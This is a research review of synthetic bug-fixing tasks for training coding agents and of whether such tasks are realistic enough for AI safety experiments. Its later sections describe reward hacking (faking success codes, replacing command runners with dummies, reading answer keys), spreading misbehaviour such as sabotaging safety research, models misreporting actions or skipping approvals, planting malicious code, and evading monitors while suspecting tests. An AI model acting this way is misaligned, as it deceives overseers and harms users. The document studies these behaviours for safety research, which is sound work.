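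Models that solve over 90% of SWE-bench Verified fail surprisingly many requested bugs, even though these are usually tiny edits to the same files. This may be partly because leaks have inflated the benchmark scores, since its fixes have been public for years. Some synthetic tasks may also be underspecified, because a problem statement written from a single failing test can omit behaviour that the other tests check. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the unsolved tasks have this fault. A solve rate of 33% therefore shows that agents usually fail these tasks, but the bugs themselves may be easier than that suggests.

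### When a group of attempts teaches something

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns from a task only when at least one attempt passes and at least one fails.

The chance of a mixed group follows from the solve rate. Suppose the model solves a task with probability p, and its n attempts are independent. All n attempts pass with probability pⁿ, and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The group is mixed in every other case, so

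P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts and p = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.43 − 0.00, or about 0.57. With p = 0.35, it is 1 − 0.00 − 0.03, or about 0.97. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p:

| Solve rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 35% or 65% | 81% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

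Easy and hard tasks can be equally likely to produce groups with both passing and failing attempts, but they affect training differently. If one of eight attempts passes, it scores +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38, so training mainly reinforces the rare success. If seven pass, each pass scores +0.38 and the single failure scores −2.65, so training mainly discourages the rare mistake.

The average solve rate of a collection can hide how few tasks are useful. If a model always solves 35% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 35% but no group is mixed. Because P(mixed) is a concave function of p, variation between tasks can only lower the share of mixed groups for a given average. Putting a collection's average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on that share. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and eight attempts, the limit is 50% on SWE-bench Verified and 96% on SWE-at-Scale+,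 but the true share could be far lower in either case.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to inject bugs into repositories in four programming languages, and a 30-billion-parameter coding model attempted each bug four times. Of the 63 groups of four attempts, 47 contained only failures, 3 contained only successes and 13 (21%) were mixed. These counts imply an overall solve rate between 10% and 20%. At that rate, between 34% and 59% of the groups would have been mixed if every task had been equally hard. Most of the mixed groups came from a few of the original issues, so the tasks useful for training were less varied than the full set.

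A task's usefulness also changes during training. As the model's solve rate on a task rises from 35% to 90%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures falls from 97% to 57%, and it keeps falling as the solve rate rises further. One reason Xiao and colleagues give for creating new tasks throughout training is that a fixed set provides less signal as the model improves.

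Developers can get some signal from uniform groups by giving partial credit, so that two failed attempts earn different rewards if one makes more of the failing tests pass. Xiao and colleagues reward partial repairs and normalise each part of the reward separately. Their model scored 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified with this method and 48.6% with GRPO.

A task is useful for fine-tuning on successful trajectories only if a stronger model (the teacher) solves it at least once and the solution contains something that the model in training (the student) can't yet do. A task that the student always fails gives no signal through GRPO but may be ideal for fine-tuning.

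### Tasks that nobody solves

A solve rate of zero doesn't show whether a task is hard or broken. Suppose a task is to fix a date library that rejects "2024-02-29", but the hidden tests also require the error for 30 February to be exactly "day exceeds month", a phrase that the problem statement never mentions. All eight attempts could add the leap-year rule correctly and still fail because their error messages are worded differently. All eight could also fail on a task with fair tests if it involved a subtle time-zone bug.

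Broken tasks make up a growing share of unsolved tasks as models improve. If 94 of every 100 tasks are valid, as in the Scale-SWE sample, and nobody can solve the six broken ones, an agent that solves half of the valid tasks leaves 53 tasks unsolved, of which 11% are broken. An agent that solves 90% of the valid tasks leaves about 15 unsolved, of which 39% are broken. Choosing the hardest tasks by solve rate alone therefore tends to select broken ones.

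Repeated failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Four failures in four attempts are consistent with a solve rate as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, and eight failures in eight attempts with a rate as high as 31%. Further failures lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

One success by a stronger model shows that an agent can pass a task's tests by starting from the problem statement. Liang and colleagues gave their 47 unsolved tasks to a stronger teacher model with the same limits on each attempt. It solved 17 of them at least once in four attempts, so those tasks were probably hard for the first model rather than broken. The other 30 remain unclear, because even a task that the teacher solves 20% of the time has a 41% chance of going unsolved in four attempts.

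A success can also be misleading, because the agent may have found a leaked answer or guessed an arbitrary detail. Liang and colleagues therefore use a teacher's solutions to a task for fine-tuning only if the teacher succeeds at least twice in four attempts. An agent that guesses the required detail 10% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 5% chance of succeeding twice or more. However, the rule also excludes most sound tasks that the teacher solves 10% of the time.

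When a task remains unsolved, the failed attempts can help show whether it is hard or its tests are faulty. If independent attempts all repair the described behaviour and then fail the same assertion, the tests are suspect. If they edit different files, or run out of time before finding the cause, the task is more likely to be hard. More than half of the failures of the model that Yang and colleagues trained ended at a limit on cost or steps, often before it had changed any source code, which gives little reason to blame the tests. Neither pattern is conclusive, because models may make the same mistake. For example, eight agents could all forget that 1900 was not a leap year, and a test for that year would still be fair.

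The developer then has to read the failing assertion and decide whether the statement, or the software's established behaviour, implies it. Giving the agent hints can help with this: if it succeeds once it knows which file contains the bug, the search was hard, but if it needs the exact error message that the tests require, the statement was incomplete. The developer should also rerun the reference fix, because a task can stop working when the environment changes. Labels for suspected faults, such as those in SWE-rebench V2, can show where to start.

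Fu and colleagues kept only tasks that were solved in one or two of four attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks and most trivial ones. A task with a 90% solve rate has only a 5% chance of being kept, compared with 70% for a task with a 35% solve rate. But the filter also removes most sound tasks that are very hard. A task with a 5% solve rate has only a 19% chance of being kept. The filter can also keep flawed tasks. If the tests require one of two equally reasonable error types, and the agent picks between them at random, the task has a 63% chance of being kept. It looks moderately difficult and produces a mix of successes and failures, but the agent can learn from it only which error type those tests require.

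### Fine-tuning experiments from 2025

The scores from the early training experiments are now out of date. In 2025, models with 32 billion parameters reached 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on R2E-Gym, 40.2% with SWE-smith and 54.6% with a mixture that included BugPilot's tasks. Each was a leading result for an open model at the time, but three of the four small models in Chen and colleagues' table now exceed 90%. The experiments are still useful for comparing kinds of task, though a result for a weak model may not hold for a strong one.

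Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of bug by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful trajectories of each kind. The model solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training on requested bugs, 8.6% after mechanical edits, 8.8% after rewrites and 9.2% after undone pull requests. The last three scores are too close to rank, given margins of error of about 1.7 points either way, but requested bugs did clearly worse. Low difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved mechanical edits almost as often as requested bugs (745 and 802 successes), yet training on mechanical edits worked much better.

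Rated difficulty had no consistent effect on training results. Yang and colleagues built four sets of 500 successful trajectories with average difficulty ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Models trained on them scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, respectively. The experiment may understate the value of hard tasks because each set contains only tasks that the teacher solved. It also used only fine-tuning, so it does not test whether difficulty matters in reinforcement learning, where difficulty determines how often a group of attempts at the same task includes both successes and failures.

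A wider range of repositories did help. With 700 trajectories in every run, the score rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of repositories between 4 and 100. This favours using a few bugs from each of many projects over thousands from one, unless the developer cares about one project in particular. A model trained on 700 trajectories from SymPy alone solved 21.2% of 22 recent SymPy tasks, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 100 repositories. The difference is in the expected direction, but 22 tasks is a small test.

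Problem statements written by a model worked about as well for training as human ones. Yang and colleagues compared kinds of problem statement using 259 training trajectories for each. The student model scored 7.8% with original issues, 7.7% with generated ones and 6.4% with fixed templates. Showing the failing test gave 7.3%, even though the teacher solved more tasks that way. The teacher's trajectories contained fewer attempts to reproduce the bug, and the student learned to do the same, trying in only 127 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 379 after training on generated issues. Jain and colleagues also found little difference between real and synthetic issues, with 400 trajectories from real issues giving 28.0% and 400 from R2E-Gym's synthetic ones giving 27.8%.

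R2E-Gym's lead over SWE-Gym is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues report 34.4% against 20.6% for models of the same size, but they trained on 3,321 trajectories, while SWE-Gym used 491. The teachers and agent programs also differed. Adding trajectories brought diminishing gains. A 14-billion-parameter model began to level off at about 800, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at 3,200.

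Sonwane and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, then continued with about 1,200 more from a single source:

| Additional training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |
| Accidental bugs, with reinforcement learning | 52.4% |

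Training on the accidental bugs gave the best score, but it was only 1.2 points above R2E-Gym's. The lead also did not carry over to a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, where fine-tuning on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2%. The results suggest that these tasks are at least as useful as the older ones, and possibly slightly more useful.

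The choice of teacher model mattered much more than the choice of bugs. GPT-5 solved more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 in all four collections, but a model trained on GPT-5's successful trajectories scored only 31.4%, compared with 49.9% for a similar model trained on Claude's. Sonwane and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 acting with almost no written explanation, which left the student little reasoning to imitate. Jain and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind, with the score falling from 34.4% to 30.4% when they removed the teacher's written thoughts. Tasks can therefore seem useless for training because of a problem in the teacher's trajectories.

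### Injected and mined tasks in 2026

Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on three task collections, using the same teacher and procedure for each. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 54.6% with SWE-smith's injected bugs, 54.8% with SWE-Gym's mined tasks and 64.0% with Scale-SWE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real data is inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data.

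The experiment doesn't isolate that difference. Scale-SWE's advantage could come from its 5,200 repositories or its 71,000 trajectories (Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of trajectories for the other two). Scale-SWE's problem statements are also synthetic, as are some of its tests. The closest comparison between injected and mined bugs is SWE-smith against SWE-Gym, and the two tied. SWE-Gym used only 11 repositories and about one twentieth as many tasks, which suggests that a mined task may be more useful for training than an injected one.

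Two mined collections can differ more than this. Fu and colleagues sampled attempts at OpenSWE and SWE-rebench tasks in the same way, applied the same filter for moderate difficulty and trained identical models:

| Training tasks | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

OpenSWE's lead over the other collection was 12.2 points with the smaller model but only 2.6 with the larger one, so a collection's value depends on which model is trained on it. OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks, and the comparison did not equalise the amounts. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps and showed no sign of levelling off. Fu and colleagues describe their difficulty filter as essential, but this comparison can't measure its effect because both collections went through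 it.

Stricter task selection may reduce the number of trajectories needed. *SWE-Next* (2026) kept only 2,308 of 102,582 candidate changes, requiring each to make at least one test pass without making any other test fail. It reports better results with fewer or similar numbers of trajectories.

Many existing tasks may be too easy for current teacher models. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 3 to 12 attempts at each task from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. Most of the solved tasks took 20 to 60 steps, which the developers take as a sign that most tasks are relatively simple. The step counts leave out the tasks that the teachers failed, so this conclusion applies only to the ones they solved.

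Adapting tasks to the student seems to help. Xiao and colleagues generated bugs that target the agent's weaknesses, and three rounds of training on them raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4%. The same number of tasks from SSR, a method in which the model injects bugs and then repairs them, raised it to 47.0%. After five rounds, the scores were 52.0% and 48.0%, and both had almost stopped improving. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of repositories, which fits SWE-smith's finding that variety of repositories matters. Training on generated tasks can also lower the score, as it did with R-Zero, a method that rewards agreement with the majority of attempts, where the score fell from 42.6% to 41.8%.

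Liang and colleagues use the teacher to decide how the student trains on each task. The student first imitates the teacher's solutions to tasks that it always failed. It then attempts the tasks again, and those it solves only some of the time go into reinforcement learning if the teacher still does better. In a small trial, after 12 steps of imitation, the student solved three of five tasks some of the time that it had always failed before. The model that injects the bugs earns a reward whenever one of its tasks qualifies for imitation or reinforcement learning.

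Starting from 101 issues, the adaptive method raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7% in three rounds. A comparison method that had the same teacher but used the tasks less selectively reached 29.9%. That 1.8-point difference is modest, and scores varied by more than a point between evaluation runs. Imitating the teacher on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks reached 30.8%. The gap between imitation and the adaptive method was wider on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that none of the methods trained on. Imitation lowered the score there from 11.0% to 9.8%, while the adaptive method raised it to 17.2%.

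## Whether generated tasks are realistic enough for safety experiments

Safety researchers use coding tasks to find out whether training teaches a model to cheat, whether cheating leads to worse behavior elsewhere, and what an agent does when it has a chance to cause harm. Even a hard, correctly graded task can produce misleading results, because the agent might act differently in real use.

### Four kinds of realism

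"Realistic" can mean at least four things, and a task can be realistic in one way without the others.

A bug looks natural if a programmer might have made it. Forgetting leap years is a natural mistake in a date library, while swapping two variables for no reason is not.

A task can also be realistic in the sense that the work resembles a real developer's session. Developers often start with a vague request, change it after seeing a result, and work on machines with odd settings, but a typical generated task provides one complete bug report and a clean container.

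A grading flaw is realistic if it arises through oversight, as flaws do in real training. Hidden tests that check only the year 2024 are an ordinary oversight, but the flaw is planted if a researcher removes the tests for other years to see whether the agent exploits the gap.

Lastly, the model may recognize or suspect that the task is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Studies of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) mainly need realistic grading flaws, because the flaws determine which shortcuts a model can learn. Evaluation awareness matters less here, because a model that concludes it is being trained is correct, and the same signs would be present in a developer's own training run.

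To study how misbehaviour spreads, researchers train a model on flawed tasks and then observe it in unrelated situations. The flaws in the training tasks must be realistic, or researchers need evidence that planted flaws have the same effect as realistic ones. During the observation, the model must not think it is being tested.

Behavioural tests put a finished model in a situation and record what it does. The session must be realistic, and the model must not suspect that it is being tested. The bug needs to look natural mainly because an odd one could raise that suspicion.

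### Bugs that engineers find plausible

Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers, each with at least three years of experience, pairs of synthetic tasks and real ones from SWE-bench Verified. The engineers saw the issue and code change for each task and judged which they would be more likely to encounter in real software development. A majority chose the synthetic bug in 61.2% of pairs for SWE-at-Scale+, in which one model describes a bug in words before another writes it, and in 55.9% for the direct version. SWE-smith's rewriting method reached 51.8% with its best model, and asking a model for a bug did much worse.

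If the engineers had seen no difference, the rate would have been about 50%. They were judging how common a bug seems, so they could choose an ordinary synthetic bug over an unusual real one. For example, the missing solution in SymPy's `nthroot_mod` is a real bug, but few engineers would expect to meet one like it. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that the synthetic bugs are more authentic than real ones.

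Chen and colleagues do not report the number of pairs or how often the engineers agreed. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so 61.2% would be barely distinguishable from chance and 55.9% would be indistinguishable from it. The engineers also read the tasks without working on them. Their verdict supports the claim that the bugs look natural, but a model exposed to thousands of generated issues might detect patterns that three engineers would miss.

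### Work that resembles a developer's session

There is less evidence on whether the work itself is realistic. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks an agent could solve and changed something its successful attempts had relied on. In one task, the log files use a different text encoding, so a simple search finds nothing. In another, a setting stops Python's package installer from looking for packages online. The agent has to discover the change itself.

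GPT-5.5 rated the 345 changed tasks on two five-point scales. For whether the changed condition could arise in practice, the average was 3.77, and 72% of tasks scored 4 or 5. For how faithfully the task reproduced that condition, the average was 4.44, and 87% scored 4 or 5. However, GPT-5.5 also designed the changes, so its ratings may be too high. The ratings also cover only the change, so a task with a plausible installer setting could still pose a problem that no developer would face.

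The changes lowered the average success rate of seven models from 84.1% to 53.4% on one of the three sets of tasks. Clean containers therefore leave out difficulties that agents would probably meet in real work.

They may also hide safety problems. In one modified task, a script blocks a common way of starting a server, with the message "Operation not permitted". Singh and colleagues count it as a success if the agent starts the server another way. In a real company, the block might be a mistake or a deliberate restriction, and a careful agent might ask before going around it. A test of whether agents respect limits needs this ambiguity, which a clean container lacks.

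Most generated tasks also lack conversation. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes separate ratings for tasks and dialogues. A task scores well if it fits the repository's purpose and somebody would benefit from the work. A dialogue scores well if the messages sound like a person wrote them and reveal information gradually, as the work requires it. The dialogue ratings compare synthetic conversations with real logs because ordinary benchmarks have no conversations.

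Simulating the developer is one way to fill this gap. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used a language model to compare simulated follow-up messages with those real developers wrote at the same point. The simulated message contained all the real requirements in 59.65% of cases and at least one, but not all, in another 29.82%. These percentages cover the 171 of 210 cases in which both the developer and the simulator wrote something substantive. If the other 39 counted as failures, the share with at least a partial match would fall from 89% to 73%.

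### Experiments on learned reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on the company's own training tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. This spread from narrow cheating to broader misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. If it happened only in a company's private environments, public generated tasks would be of little use for studying it.

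Three later experiments used other environments:

| Environment | Models | How the model learned of the flaws | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's production coding tasks | undisclosed Anthropic model | documents in training, or hints | strong and consistent |
| CodeContests with three planted flaws | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | documents, hints or both | uneven |
| Varied coding tasks with many flaws | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS (120B) | by trial and error | almost none |
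| 103 problems with wrong tests | Llama 3.3 (70B) | hints | clear increase |

The CodeContests experiment is an open replication by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers took programming competition problems from the CodeContests collection and made the grading vulnerable to three tricks, such as ending the program with a success code before any test runs. All four models learned to cheat when given hints. Without hints, after training on documents that described the tricks, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

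The rate of later misbehaviour varied widely between tests. After one run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one scenario but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three other tests.

The experiment with varied tasks used only reinforcement learning, without hints or documents, and the models still found the flaws. GPT-OSS, for example, learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. The habit carried over to some new environments, mostly similar ones. But training produced almost no additional misbehaviour on six behavioural tests from Anthropic's work.

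The fourth experiment used the least natural tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) changed the tests for 103 programming problems to contradict the problem statements, as in the benchmark ImpossibleBench, so passing them shows that the model has cheated. The prompt described the available ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and only these models became more misaligned on a combined score of ten measures.

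Misbehaviour can therefore spread without production environments. It spread clearly with deliberately wrong tests and hardly at all with a much wider range of flaws. The experiments differ in several other ways, so they do not show that realism is irrelevant.

One difference between the experiments is the model used. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model used in two of them, showed little or no spread in either. Fine-tuning it on examples of insecure code did make it misaligned, however.

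The experiments also differed in what the researchers told the models about the tricks. In all three experiments where misbehaviour spread, they had described the tricks to the model. Such a description may lead a model to treat cheating as a sign of generally bad character, whereas a model that finds the tricks itself may learn them only as techniques. But in AISI's runs, hints did not make GPT-OSS-120B misbehave much more.

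AISI also scored the behavioural tests more strictly, after finding that the original scoring counted confused or meaningless answers as misaligned. The stricter scoring could explain some of the gap between its results and Anthropic's.

Jose and Stastny found that the same flawed tasks can affect a model very differently depending on how it understands the flaws. When they added an instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. Training on documents with a similar message instead raised misalignment scores to between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that received only the hints. This evidence comes from one model and one short training procedure, and Jose and Stastny note that AISI found no measurable benefit from instructions like theirs.

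None of these experiments isolated the effect of realism, which would require training the same model in the same way on natural and planted flaws that allow similar shortcuts.

### Flaws that nobody planted

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides naturally occurring flaws for such a comparison. It contains 331 command-line environments, all copied from public benchmarks, whose graders an agent can fool. The tasks include software engineering, system administration, machine learning and security. The flaws are in the individual tasks, not in the shared software that runs them, so no single repair would remove them all.

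One study started with 1,860 tasks and added an instruction to look for ways to pass the grader without doing the work. More than 40,000 attempts produced at least one cheat on 395 tasks. A more thorough search with three models, followed by automatic classification and manual spot checks, confirmed 331 of these, or 18% of the original tasks. The share was between 13% and 24% in each of the five source collections.

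The release includes 3,632 successful hacks. In 2,243 of them, the solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. Some involved making up the expected output, reading the answer key or replacing system programs. A hack can belong to more than one category.

The counts show that flaws exist, but not how often an agent would exploit them without encouragement. Even with encouragement, the models behaved very differently. In the second search, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 attempts and cheated in 1,119, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it honestly in 38 and cheated in 1,495.

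The dataset also lets researchers test monitors, which read an agent's trajectory and flag misconduct. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a GPT-5.4 monitor caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only commands and their results. The 82% is probably too high for ordinary use because, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains, the reasoning in the original trajectories still refers to the instruction to cheat. When Bercovich and colleagues had a model rewrite the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, the monitor caught 62%.

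Planted flaws are easier to measure because researchers know where they are and can detect automatically when an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds of flaw to 89 command-line tasks: a hidden solution and readable tests. This method misses any other shortcut the agent finds. Planted flaws therefore suit a study that compares how often different models take the same shortcut, but a study of which shortcuts models discover needs natural flaws like those in Terminal Wrench.

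### Whether the model takes the task for a test

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) measured whether models can tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulations used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. Another copy of the tested model then judged whether the simulated session or a real one was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated session about half the time.

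Some test scenarios are suspicious in themselves, such as those that give a model an unexpected opportunity to copy itself to another server. To isolate flaws in the simulation, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Each simulation began with the real user's first message, and the judge compared it with the original session.

Two changes each improved the simulations for most models, but combining them did not help further. In the first, the tested model criticises the simulator's messages and chooses the most convincing version. In the second, the tested model runs inside the actual Claude Code program, so that its instructions and tools match real use. Even with the better change, the simulations won fewer than 20% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model could therefore usually recognise a simulation even when the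 task was real.

The tested models were the only judges, and nobody checked their judgements against human ones. Differences are also easier to notice in a direct comparison than while working on a task. Generated tasks may be more convincing than Petri's simulations because they run real commands on real code, while Petri's command results are invented, but the experiment did not test this.

In some tests, models already often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigation of the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse,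 or by how much.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and let mₛ and mᵤ be the rates of misconduct with and without suspicion. The observed rate is

m = q·mₛ + (1 − q)·mᵤ

Suppose that q is 0.95 and m is 1%. The model might misbehave in 1% of runs whether or not it suspects a test. Or it might never misbehave when suspicious, in which case it misbehaves in 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, of the runs without suspicion. Both cases give the same overall rate. Seeing no misconduct in 100 runs is not much more reassuring, because only five of them would be free of suspicion, and five clean runs are consistent with a misconduct rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

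Making a test more realistic can increase or decrease the misconduct it reveals, depending on the model. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made a wider range of scenarios more realistic, concerning behaviour increased in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but decreased in GPT-5.5. The realistic scenarios were subtler for all four models. GPT-5.5 had often reacted to blatant wrongdoing with drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, but it seldom did so in the realistic versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were placed inside routine work.

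### The argument that cheap tasks are enough

The case for using cheap generated tasks in safety work depends on four premises:

1. Misconduct depends on the opportunities a task offers, so the bug need not be real.
2. Generated tasks have the same kinds of grading flaws as the tasks developers train on.
3. A test can be informative even if the model suspects that it is a test.
4. Low cost allows enough tasks to make up for the weaknesses of each one.

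The results with deliberately wrong tests support the premise about opportunities, since contest problems with no natural bug were enough to produce wider misbehaviour. But some misconduct requires a long session. In the more realistic audits, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed or skipped a required approval, and shorter audits gave it fewer opportunities to do so. Researchers could make generated tasks longer and add a simulated user, but this makes the tasks more expensive and brings back the problem of models recognising the simulation. The premise is therefore sound for tampering with tests and weaker for misconduct that involves other people.

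The premise about flaws has good support because developers, including the makers of GLM-5, train on generated tasks. Their models therefore encounter the weak tests and accidental leaks in these tasks during real training. Public collections may contain more obvious flaws than the tasks companies train on, since companies may clean theirs first, but cleaning misses many flaws, as General Reasoning found during its training run. Researchers can also study a collection before and after cleaning, but they cannot easily check whether it resembles another company's private tasks.

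A more serious problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. It might then behave well only because it expects to be watched, or badly because it believes that nothing is at stake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second concern. It examines an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to plant malicious code in software used by people outside the test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their argument gives no reason to trust good behaviour when the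 model suspects a test.

Generated tasks are cheap enough to collect in large samples, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If one model writes every issue in the same style, all the tasks may reveal that they are tests in the same way. Low cost also lets a team measure how this affects behavior, by running 500 tasks with the usual issue text and the same 500 with text written by people. If the misconduct rate were around 5%, the comparison could detect a difference of about three percentage points. A large number of tasks is therefore a good substitute for realism only if researchers use it to vary the features that make tasks look suspicious.

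The argument works well for studies of how models learn to exploit graders, but it does not justify concluding that a model is safe because it behaved well on generated tasks.

### A real repository that looks generated

A harder case combines real code with signs of an artificial task. Suppose a team undoes a real leap-year fix in a date library and replaces the project's history with a single commit so that the agent can't find the fix. A language model writes the issue, using the same headings and kind of example script as thousands of other generated issues. The bug is natural, but the agent may immediately recognise the task as artificial.

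Neither sign is conclusive, because developers sometimes download only the latest commit to save time, and many projects give users a form for reporting bugs. But together they can be strong evidence of a test. Suppose that each sign appears in every generated task but in only 5% of real sessions, and that in real sessions they occur independently. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a test by 20. If a model's initial estimate of the chance of a test is 1%, it should rise to 17% after one sign and to 80% after both.

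The team can remove one sign that a task is artificial by keeping the project's history up to the base commit, which looks normal and doesn't include the fix. The issue text is harder to make realistic. The user's original report would be more natural, but most of the pull requests undone to create tasks have none. The model may also remember the original report and the fix.

Whether the remaining signs matter depends on the experiment. The team could use the task unchanged to study reward hacking during training, since developers train on tasks with the same signs. To study how misbehaviour spreads, the team could use the task for training but would need less recognisable situations afterwards.

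How much a behavioural test reveals depends on the type of misconduct. If the agent makes the library accept only the date in the visible test, it has ignored the request, whether or not a real user sent it. If it adds a hidden security hole, the evidence is less clear, because the agent may have correctly concluded that the library has no real users. Its action would then reveal less about how it would treat real users. In the July incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated.

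Good behaviour would be the hardest result to interpret. The team could first ask the model to compare its session with real ones, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did, and then repeat the test with the full earlier history and a human-written issue. If the model recognised the new version as a test much less often and still behaved well, the result would be more convincing. If it recognised both versions equally often, the comparison would not show how it behaves when it suspects nothing.
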